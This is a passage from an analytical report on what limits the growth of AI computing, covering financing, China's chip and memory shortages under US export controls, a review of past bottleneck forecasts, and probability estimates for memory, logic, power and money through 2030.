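Money can buy any of the other inputs. It limits AI computing when buyers can't or won't pay for chips, memory and power that suppliers could provide. Patel put the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at about $600 billion and spending across the whole supply chain at around $1 trillion. The larger figure matches the cost of the 20 gigawatts he expected the United States to add, at about $50 billion per gigawatt, although some of the money pays for later years.

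Spending on this scale takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profit, so further growth depends more on borrowing. If additions grew 1.8-fold a year at the same cost per gigawatt, they would cost $1.8 trillion in 2027 and over $3 trillion in 2028.

Higher interest rates alone probably wouldn't stop AI scaling. One more percentage point of interest on $50 billion is $0.5 billion a year, while a gigawatt rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to Patel's interviewer. Lenders care much more about whether the tenant will still be paying in year four. Patel says suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI for about four months because they didn't believe it had the money, then changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. Lack of money limited one of the largest buyers for a while, but others were willing to take the chips.

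At current rents, a B200 also pays for itself in about nine months, according to 中财网. If that figure assumes Ornn's rent of $8.92 an hour, the implied cost is about $59,000 per chip. The large labs pay much less under long contracts. At 400,000 accelerators per gigawatt, $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year is about $2.90 to $3.70 per chip an hour, so a chip would take roughly two years to pay back, before running costs. This leaves lenders a margin on a five-year contract, but a far thinner one than the nine-month figure suggests.

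The weak point is the customer revenue that ultimately pays for renting chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices have plunged in 2026 because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while chip rents have risen. Customers are using more AI, but growth in their spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told him that the heaviest business users are slowing their spending the most.

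By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A lab that paid the new rents and charged the new token prices would need to sell about 2.9 times as many tokens per chip-hour to keep the same revenue per dollar of rent. Phillips concludes that the industry's costs are increasingly out of line with its prices. This is probably too pessimistic for the leading labs, which rent much of their computing at older prices and keep finding cheaper ways to run their models. It fits newer companies better because they rent at current market prices.

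Revenue growth has been uneven. Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026, and SemiAnalysis thought it would have added more if it had had more computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. A company whose revenue has stopped growing will find it harder to promise a supplier five years of rising payments.

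Investors have also become more nervous. An index of American-listed chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Parekh quotes a report that CoreWeave and the rival cloud company Nebius both fell 11% in one day in late November. Falling chip stocks are weak evidence of a financing limit, because more supply would also hurt chipmakers' profits. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its public offering in November, enough to rent 6 to 8 gigawatts for a year at the prices given by Patel's interviewer.

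By early December 2026, signs of a financing limit had appeared mainly among smaller companies. Small clouds needed Nvidia's guarantees, some startups were subletting servers, and rents for small clusters had fallen. But the largest buyers still wanted more, and neither TSMC nor SK Hynix had reported a wave of cancelled orders. In mid-October, TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue about 14% above the third quarter's. Customers order wafers months before they need them, so if lenders began to pull back in November, the effect would not appear in TSMC's sales until well into 2027.

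## China under export controls: what happens when one input is cut off

China is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when buyers can't get an input at any price, which price data alone can't show. US export controls restrict its access to accelerators, HBM and advanced chipmaking machines. China has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen think its power boom could help it narrow the gap with the United States (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). Money doesn't seem to be the main limit either. Shilov reports that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has put off selling its chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

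### The controls and the rush before them

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, including many that foreign factories make with US technology, and of the machines that make such chips. A year later it adjusted the chip thresholds and restricted more machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on memory on 2 December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), it covers HBM that delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre, and it can apply to stacks from outside the United States, such as those from the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. A narrow exception lets US and allied companies send slower HBM to Chinese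 packaging sites, mainly for chips that are not restricted themselves. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), the same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and put 140 entities on a trade blacklist.

Suppliers had until 31 December to comply with the HBM rule, which the press had been reporting for months was coming. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, 7 million of them from Samsung in that last month. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so those 7 million were enough for 875,000 accelerators, slightly more than Huawei made in all of 2025. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million logic chips from TSMC, in violation of the controls. With these stocks, its output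 rose from about 507,000 accelerators in 2024 to about 805,000 in 2025, the first full year of the HBM ban.

### What Huawei can make

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The full Epoch AI report expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the edges of the uncertainty ranges. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4% for 2026, and 2% for 2027 even if Huawei makes four million chips that year.

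Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how Huawei is coping without free access to HBM.

| Accelerator | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators in 2026, and concluded that Huawei couldn't make even a million. Their HBM forecast was about right by Epoch AI's figure, but that figure relies on SemiAnalysis's later estimates of Chinese memory production, so it isn't an independent check. Their forecast of Huawei's total output was too low, mainly because half of its chips now use no HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of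 foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Satellite images also show the gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2. It applies Epoch AI's satellite method to the campus and matches the power capacity with the chips Huawei had sold about four months before each building opened. Of the other Chinese sites reviewed, probably only two match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the campus at 170 megawatts of IT power, which is 14% to 18% of Colossus 2's, depending on which estimate of Colossus 2 is right. Horinger therefore uses two to two and a half times as much power as Colossus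 2 for the same computing.

### Separating memory from logic

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that relies on Chinese HBM into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

The amount of usable HBM depends on how many wafers go into making it and how many of the finished stacks work. Computing power per gigabyte of HBM depends on the processor and how much memory the designer puts beside it.

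| Year | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | about 200× |
| 2028 | 11× | 9× | about 100× |

If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia in 2026 and enough logic to go with it, the gap between them would shrink from 200-fold to 2.7-fold. This is an accounting exercise in which Epoch AI assumes that memory is the limiting input through 2028, but other evidence supports that assumption. Patel and colleagues calculated that China's leading-edge logic lines could support over five million 910Cs in 2026, far more than its memory could. They also report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls during trade talks but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools, which it probably would have done if it were short of logic.

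Epoch AI expects that by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter about as much as the lack of memory. This depends partly on Nvidia's own memory shortage, because Epoch AI assumes the Rubin Ultra will have 256 GB of HBM, a quarter of what Nvidia first planned. If Nvidia kept the full terabyte, the chip would have roughly a quarter as much computing power per gigabyte, and the total gap would be nearer 25-fold than 100-fold. Huawei could also put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more logic wafers for the same amount of HBM.

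### What the substitutes cost

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 accelerators, against 72 in an Nvidia rack, and the company plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 this year. At 4-bit precision, about 486 Ascend 950s match the peak speed of 72 Nvidia B300s. Even with the smaller 96 GB version of the 950DT, those chips would hold 47 TB of HBM, compared with 21 TB in the Nvidia rack. Matching Nvidia's speed this way therefore uses more than twice as much HBM, the input China is shortest of. In the largest systems, distant chips also share links, which can slow them down.

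Software also makes it harder to replace Western chips with Chinese ones. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecasts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

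SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns with repeated DUV exposures. Its best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan's estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes.

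The process also yields fewer working chips, especially when the chips are large. In Epoch AI's illustration, a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137 mm² phone chips working would leave only 12% of 800 mm² AI chips working. At that rate, shrinking a chip from 665 to 400 mm², as Huawei did between the 910C and the 950, would raise the share that work from 18% to 35%. But a smaller chip has less room for arithmetic circuits. To make up for this in the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030.

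Chinese HBM production is growing quickly from a small base. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Its HBM is about two generations behind, and Chinese chip designers other than Huawei also want a share of it. If China started two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Even in this optimistic scenario, Huawei's output would be less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in 2028.

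Huawei's 950PR chip uses no HBM, but it reads its memory only half as fast as the 910C does. Huawei built it for processing prompts, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, and saves its HBM for the 950DT, which generates answers.

Smuggling is the least certain channel for HBM. Epoch AI estimates its scale from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

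Chinese companies also get computing power by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a forecast from the South China Morning Post that they will have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's entire output for the year. But others can cut off this access, and new US export rules have already ended some foreign customers' rentals.

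Chinese developers also make models that need less hardware, such as DeepSeek's models with compressed caches. Their methods let China do more with its chips but don't necessarily close the gap, because the developers publish many of them and Nvidia's customers can use them too.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

The best Chinese models lag much less than Chinese chips do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with closed ones. It counts the days since a public closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. On Epoch AI's index, open models have been four months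 behind on average since January.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and a model's ability depended only on that compute, a three-month lag would correspond to about a 1.5-fold gap in compute. Huawei's 25-fold gap would correspond to a lag of two years.

The two gaps differ partly because Huawei's share measures how much computing China can add, while an index score measures the best single model. A million rented H100-equivalents running at a tenth of peak speed could do a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month, if one developer had all of them. A chip shortage therefore limits how many experiments developers can run and how many users they can serve long before it makes a frontier-sized run impossible. The HBM stockpile also lasted into 2026, so the models released so far don't show what happens after it runs out.

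Efficiency probably explains some of the rest. Moonshot attributes the gains of the earlier Kimi K3 to changes it made in architecture and training. But Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base and received substantially more reinforcement learning compute. At least one Chinese developer therefore had more compute available, and using it helped.

US companies offer another explanation, distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. This would let Chinese developers benefit from computing that American companies paid for. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a recent push against the practice by US agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from copying, and 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro is a counterexample because it improved after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. This is weak evidence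 because the defences may not stop all distillation, and the model's base dates from before they were strengthened.

Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train on. This difference would be expected if some open models owe part of their scores to distillation or to training on similar questions. But even a ten-month lag corresponds to only about a fourfold difference in training compute. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

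Researchers disagree on the trend in the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap, 9.8 months, in December 2024, the month of the HBM rule, and a gap of 3.4 months for the best open model in mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap in January 2025, a month after the rule. The controls look useless in the first series and effective in the second, so neither is much good for judging them.

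Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon faces no export controls. The gap evidently depends on how hard a company tries to build a leading open model as well as on how many chips it can buy.

### How much the HBM ban caused

The effects of individual export controls on China are hard to separate because the United States restricted accelerators, chipmaking machines and memory in overlapping rounds. There is also no China without controls to compare with. Beijing's choices and differences in investment matter too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China as stuck in regulatory limbo while Beijing pushes Chinese chips. A comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* put American companies' investment at four to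 five times that of their Chinese counterparts in 2025.

The best estimate of the HBM ban's effect comes from China's spare logic capacity. With enough memory to make five million 910Cs, Huawei would have produced the equivalent of about 3.8 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's 2026 output instead of 4%. This implies that the memory shortage cut Huawei's output about fourfold, and that Nvidia would still have had a sixfold lead because Huawei's chips are weaker and fewer. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, because five million 910Cs would need 640 million GB of HBM, over a fifth of the world's 2025 supply if we assume a price of $12 per gigabyte. Without a ban, Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia for that memory in a market that was already short. The ban therefore probably moved a lot of computing power from China to American companies, and may have changed the world total much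 less.

Companies that face a shortage but no ban can pay more, sign longer contracts or wait for new factories, but they are still making some of the same design changes as Huawei. Like Huawei, Nvidia planned separate chips for reading prompts. It is also considering less memory for the Rubin Ultra, and SK Hynix's customers are asking for shorter HBM stacks. China's experience is therefore a fairly good guide to how chip designers respond when memory is short. China's spare electricity helped only by letting Huawei run less efficient chips.

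The three-month lag is a much worse guide to what would happen to the leading companies. Chinese developers can see which methods worked for others and may be able to train on stronger models' answers. If OpenAI or Anthropic lost most of their new chips, they would have no stronger public model to learn from, so their progress could slow far more than China's has.

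## How earlier bottleneck forecasts turned out, and a method for the next one

China's memory shortage was easy to foresee once the United States announced the export ban. Elsewhere, which input is the limit depends on investment decisions at many separate companies, and forecasters have a mixed record of predicting their combined effect.

### The 2024 ceilings

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030 under each of four limits.

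| Limit | Largest run in 2030, 80% range (FLOP) | Middle value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 2×10²⁹ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 9×10²⁹ |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 3×10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² | 2×10³¹ |

The middle value for chips is Epoch AI's median, and the others are midpoints of its ranges on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit them first and chips next. The ranges were too wide to be confident in that order. If the power and chip ranges were independent and bell-shaped on a log scale, there was about a one-in-four chance that the chip limit would be lower than the power limit.

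The power estimate started from about 40 gigawatts of capacity across all US data centres. Epoch AI assumed this would grow 15% a year, to 90 gigawatts in 2030, and subtracted 60 for other uses, which left 30 for AI. It guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of that and could put 80% of its share, about 8 gigawatts, into one training run.

Epoch AI's estimate of the power available for AI in the United States in 2030 now looks too low. Chip sales imply about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2025. If 50% to 70% of that was in the United States, the country had 15 to 21 gigawatts. Dylan Patel expected it to add another 20 in 2026. If it adds only half that much, it will still be close to Epoch AI's central figure for 2030 four years early. Chip efficiency has also improved faster than Epoch AI assumed, by about 40% a year instead of 28%. At the faster rate,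 a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need a little over 3 gigawatts instead of 6.

The chip estimate may also prove too low. Epoch AI's median estimate was that a single training run would have access to about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. It assumed that one run could use about 26% of the world's chips, so the world total would be nearly 400 million. Designers had sold 20 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make another 23 million in 2026. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 400 million in the first half of 2029.

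The forecast of training run size is on track. Epoch AI assumed fourfold annual growth from about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, which gives 8×10²⁶ after two years, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly took nearly 10²⁷. Run size would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year from here to reach 2×10²⁹ by the end of 2030.

### Scoring the forecasts

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reexamined compute, investment, data, hardware and energy. It found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030 and expected total installed computing power to grow 2.3-fold a year. Its list of what could break the trend began with investor sentiment and regulation, followed by shortages of chips or energy. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 likewise expected neither power nor chips to stop scaling before 2030.

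In his March 2026 interview, Patel described the limit moving from packaging to power and data centres, then to logic and memory, and finally to EUV machines in 2028 or 2029.

| Forecast | What it said | What followed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | High-quality text runs out by 2024 | Developers kept training on larger datasets | Wrong |
| Mark Liu of TSMC, September 2023 | Packaging stays short until about March 2025 | AI designers' share of packaging fell from 99% to 83% after that quarter | Right |
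| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 2×10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030, with power limiting first | Run size is on trend, but chip components have been the main limit so far | Size on track, order doubtful |
| Common view in 2024 and 2025 | Power is the limit | Power delayed particular sites while chip designers used nearly all the packaging and then nearly all the HBM | Right for some sites, wrong for the world |
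| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Trends can continue to 2030 | Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year | On track |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Neither power nor chips stop scaling before 2030 | Growth has continued | Too early to say |
| Patel, March 2026 | Packaging, power, logic and memory, then EUV | Logic and memory are both short in 2026 | Right so far, EUV still open |

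Patel's sequence deserves less credit as a forecast than it seems to, because most of it had already happened when he described it. The component counts also don't support a separate power phase in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the limit moved directly from packaging to memory that year. Different inputs can limit chip production and operating capacity for a few months, so both accounts may be partly right.

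Forecasters who say that scaling can continue have done better than those who name the next limit, partly because continued scaling is easier to predict. Correctly predicting it is also poor evidence of skill in naming limits, since a shortage can slow the industry for years without breaking a trend that runs to 2030.

### Why the 2024 forecast missed memory

In 2024, Epoch AI named high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging as the two things then holding back chip production, and reported that HBM was nearly sold out until 2026. But it combined the two into a single growth rate for chips, 30% to 100% a year, and did not estimate a separate limit for memory.

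Epoch AI's approach would have worked if memory per chip had stayed the same. In an appendix, Epoch AI noted that arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth improve at different rates, but held the relationship between them fixed for simplicity. Nvidia then increased memory per chip from 80 GB on the H100 to 288 GB on the B300. The number of chips could therefore grow within Epoch AI's range while memory demand grew much faster.

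Epoch AI's forecast also depended on the question it asked, which was about the size of the largest training run. Ordinary training needs far less memory bandwidth than generating long answers does, and Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would spend 80% of its compute on training by 2030. Soon afterwards, reasoning models, which generate long chains of thought before they answer, became important, and OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute on serving users.

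Much of the growth in HBM in 2024 came from converting lines that had made ordinary DRAM. Memory makers can keep doing this only while ordinary DRAM is plentiful and less profitable than HBM, and neither was true by early 2026. Epoch AI's sources expected HBM to grow 45% to 60% a year, but in 2025 the four main US chip designers' spending on it grew 2.6-fold and the whole HBM market grew 1.9-fold.

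Those two growth rates are enough to date the shortage. The designers took 67% of the market in 2024. If their needs grow 2.6-fold a year and supply grows 1.9-fold, their share reaches 100% after ln(1/0.67) ÷ ln(2.6/1.9), or about 1.3 years, which is late 2025. Their actual share was 97% in the last quarter of 2025. This only checks the arithmetic, because nobody had the growth rates in advance. A forecaster who had assumed 60% growth for both would have predicted no shortage.

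The 2024 analysis also gave too little weight to logic capacity as a constraint. Epoch AI calculated that two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity, and expected AI chips to take around 20% of leading-edge wafers by 2030. It mentioned that AI could come to dominate the newest lines, as Apple did in 2023 with about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm output, but left this possibility out of its main forecast. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis was forecasting that AI would take 86% of 3 nm wafers in 2027.

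### Whether lead time explains what lasted

The packaging shortage eased faster than TSMC had planned. In 2024 the company aimed for 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and 60% annual growth through 2026, or about 54,000 a month at the end of 2025. It reached about 66,000. Memory and 3 nm logic have stayed short because both need new factories, which take two to three years to build, while packaging lines are simpler. So far, lead time has been a good guide to which shortages ease and which last.

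Companies got around much of the power limit with gas turbines, piston engines and fuel cells on site, although power should have been the most stubborn limit by lead time alone. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that new transmission lines take about ten years, that the queue to connect a power plant averaged five years, and that a transformer could take two years to arrive. Patel notes that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50.

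The relevant lead time is therefore that of the fastest acceptable substitute. For power, this can be little more than a year. HBM has no good substitute when a model is generating answers, so its relevant lead time is the time it takes to build a memory factory.

The delay before suppliers decide to build also counts. According to Patel, memory makers waited at least a year after the need was foreseeable, while TSMC started earlier on packaging, whose shortage was obvious in 2023. A forecaster should include the time since the last investment decision as well as the construction time.

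Data and latency limits differ from other limits because no one has to build anything to relax them. New experiments raised estimates of the stock of usable text and the largest useful batch size, sometimes within a few days. Forecasts based on how developers trained models at the time have been the least accurate.

### A procedure

For each input, a forecaster can record the following:

1. AI's current share of supply, measured against capacity where possible, since sales don't reveal idle lines.
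2. Supply growth that companies have already committed to, such as factories under construction.
3. Growth in AI's need for the input if nothing else were short, including changes in how much each chip uses.
4. The lead time for more supply, counted from the decision to build.
5. Substitutes, and release valves such as phone makers who would give up wafers at a higher price.

The last item sets the largest share of supply that AI could plausibly take. If AI now takes a share *u* and could take at most *m*, need grows by a factor *n* each year and supply by a factor *g*, then need exceeds supply after

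*t* = ln(*m*/*u*) ÷ ln(*n*/*g*) years.

If supply grows at least as fast as need, this never happens. Stanford's calculator leaves out *m* and *u*, so it can't be used to calculate a date.

Leading-edge logic is a simple example. AI takes just under 60% of 3 nm wafers in 2026. If AI's demand for them grows 1.8-fold a year and total output grows 25% a year, AI would need 86% of output in 2027, which matches SemiAnalysis' forecast, and 124% in 2028. The forecaster should then repeat the calculation with different growth rates, because the answer is often very sensitive to them.

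To score the forecast later, the forecaster also has to decide in advance which changes in rents, the number of uninstalled chips and suppliers' orders would count as evidence for each limit.

### How fast need will grow

Growth in demand is the least certain figure, and forecasts of it changed sharply in November 2026. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis cut its spending forecasts 11 days after its previous update. Its forecast for 2027 is now $627 billion, down 19%. *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives cuts of 28% for 2028 and 40% for 2030. SemiAnalysis attributes the cuts more to slower revenue growth at AI labs and tighter financing than to delays in opening 5.8 gigawatts of US data centres.

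Under the new forecast, spending would grow only about 14% a year between 2027 and 2030. Wafer demand should be less affected, since 456X Semi-AI attributes the cuts mostly to lower prices. 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调AI算力预测！* (2026) reports that the forecast for the total area of logic silicon shipped from 2026 to 2030 fell by only 17%. The power forecast fell by about a third, and 60% of the 2030 reduction came from chips that will draw less power than SemiAnalysis had expected. EconoTimes reports cuts of up to 59% to the power forecast, but those seem to apply only to Nvidia's chips.

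Other evidence points to faster growth. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Patel told another interviewer that the shortage would persist because models take on new tasks faster than the industry adds computing capacity, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together would have more than 100 gigawatts by 2030 (龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*). The token counts and the revenue figures can both be right, because customers may want many more tokens at falling prices without spending enough to pay for the chips, and suppliers build factories for customers who can pay.

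The table therefore uses a fast case, in which the gigawatts of compute that AI companies want to add grow 1.8-fold a year, and a slow case, in which they grow 1.4-fold. Even the slow case is well above the growth that 14% more spending a year would buy at constant prices.

| Input | AI's share of supply | Yearly growth in supply | Need exceeds supply, fast case | Need exceeds supply, slow case |
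| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory (HBM) | 97%, late 2025 | 1.45 to 1.6-fold | Already | Already, but could ease in 2028 |
| Logic (3 nm) | Just under 60%, 2026 | About 1.25-fold | 2028 | 2031 |
| Packaging | 87%, 2025 | 1.6 to 1.9-fold | 2027 or never | Never |
| EUV machines | 25%, 2026 | About 1.25-fold | 2030 | After 2030 |
| Powered sites (US) | – | Roughly flat to 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

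The HBM supply rates are the 2024 projections. These proved too low for 2025, but few new factories are due before late 2027. The logic rate is the one that makes SemiAnalysis' two shares consistent with 1.8-fold growth. The packaging rates come from Epoch AI's and TrendForce's estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026.

By this calculation, 28 to 36 gigawatts of powered sites are needed in 2027, while SynMax expects a little over 20 to open in the United States. This may overstate the gap. Patel expected 20 gigawatts to open in 2026. If only 12 do, which is about the share of planned capacity that Goldman Sachs expects to open, staying on the trend of 1.8-fold growth would require about 22 in 2027. However, a shortfall in 2026 would itself be some evidence of a shortage of sites.

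Text needs a separate calculation. DeepSeek's latest model used 33 trillion tokens from a stock of roughly 300 trillion effective tokens. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the text a run needs grows about 2.2-fold a year, so the largest run would need the whole stock in 2029. But many companies can train on the same text, and a run can go ahead with less than the ideal amount.

### Probabilities

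The table gives the chance that each input will be the main limit on the world's total AI computing for most of the period. The money input includes customers' willingness to pay.

| Input | 2027 | 2028–2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 50% | 27% |
| Power and buildings | 17% | 19% |
| Leading-edge logic | 15% | 17% |
| Money | 12% | 24% |
| Packaging | 4% | 3% |
| EUV machines | 1% | 9% |
| Data | 1% | 1% |

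These are judgements informed by the calculations, since the formula gives dates and not probabilities.

Memory is the most likely bottleneck in 2027 because it is already short and almost no new factories can add supply before the end of that year. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). His warning is stronger evidence than a memory seller's would be, because Intel's customers have to buy the memory. Memory's probability is only 50% because logic and US sites are close behind, which makes the order hard to predict.

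Whether the memory shortage lasts beyond 2027 depends on whether supply can catch up with demand. Suppose memory makers can meet 80% of need at the end of 2026. In the slow case, 60% annual growth in supply would close the gap in the second half of 2028, while 45% growth would take more than six years. In the fast case, the gap would widen at either rate. The 2028 date is consistent with the forecast of the head of the memory company Team Group, who expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and supply and demand to balance no earlier than late 2028 (Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

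Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors have started to worry about a memory surplus, and SemiAnalysis now expects HBM to get cheaper. Parekh cites a report that TSMC, a possible new supplier, is drawing up plans to make 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request, but Patel doesn't expect that technology until around the end of the decade.

Money is almost as likely as memory to be the limit on scaling in 2028–2030. Financing and lab revenue prompted the November revision, and *AI in 2030* listed this kind of risk before chips or energy. But a single quarter of slower revenue is weak evidence, and AI companies have quickly regained their ability to raise money before.

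Power and buildings could limit AI in either period. The IEA finds that electricity production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres (reported in Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). At a trade forum in October, research firms named power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as hurdles beyond chips (Liu 2026, *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*). The limit may also be labour. Abilene had about 5,000 workers for 1.2 gigawatts, so building 100 gigawatts at once in the same way would take about 400,000, and the whole country has only roughly 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a huge constraint, but expects builders to get around it by assembling more of each data centre in factories.

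Logic could become the limit in 2027 if memory makers do better than expected, or in 2028 if demand grows quickly. The main relief would come from the 2 nm process. Phone makers are moving to it, which frees 3 nm wafers, and AI chips will follow. Packaging is unlikely to be the limit because TSMC expands it to match its wafer supply and can send work to other companies.

The estimated chance that EUV is the next limit is only 9%, well below what Patel's sequence suggests. In the fast case, AI would need more EUV machines in 2030 than the world has, but in the slow case it would need only about 40% of them. The fast case would also add about 390 gigawatts of AI capacity between 2028 and 2030. At normal rates of use, that capacity would draw two to three times as much power as the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2030, so another input would probably run short before EUV machines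 did. A shortage of EUV machines would leave chipmakers with finished cleanrooms standing empty, which would distinguish it from an ordinary shortage of logic or memory.

### Figures that would change the order

The most important figure is how fast need grows. If growth stays near 1.8-fold a year, money is unlikely to be the limit, logic and memory are the leading candidates in 2028, and EUV becomes a serious candidate by 2030. If growth falls below 1.4-fold, the memory constraint probably eases and money becomes the limit. Quarterly revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic will show a change in growth sooner than chip sales will, because labs commit to buying chips long before they use them.

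The amount of HBM per chip could matter as much as the total HBM supply. If Nvidia gave the Rubin Ultra the terabyte it first planned instead of 256 GB, memory would probably remain the limit well past 2028. A further cut would make logic and packaging more likely to be the limit, since the same memory would be spread over more chips.

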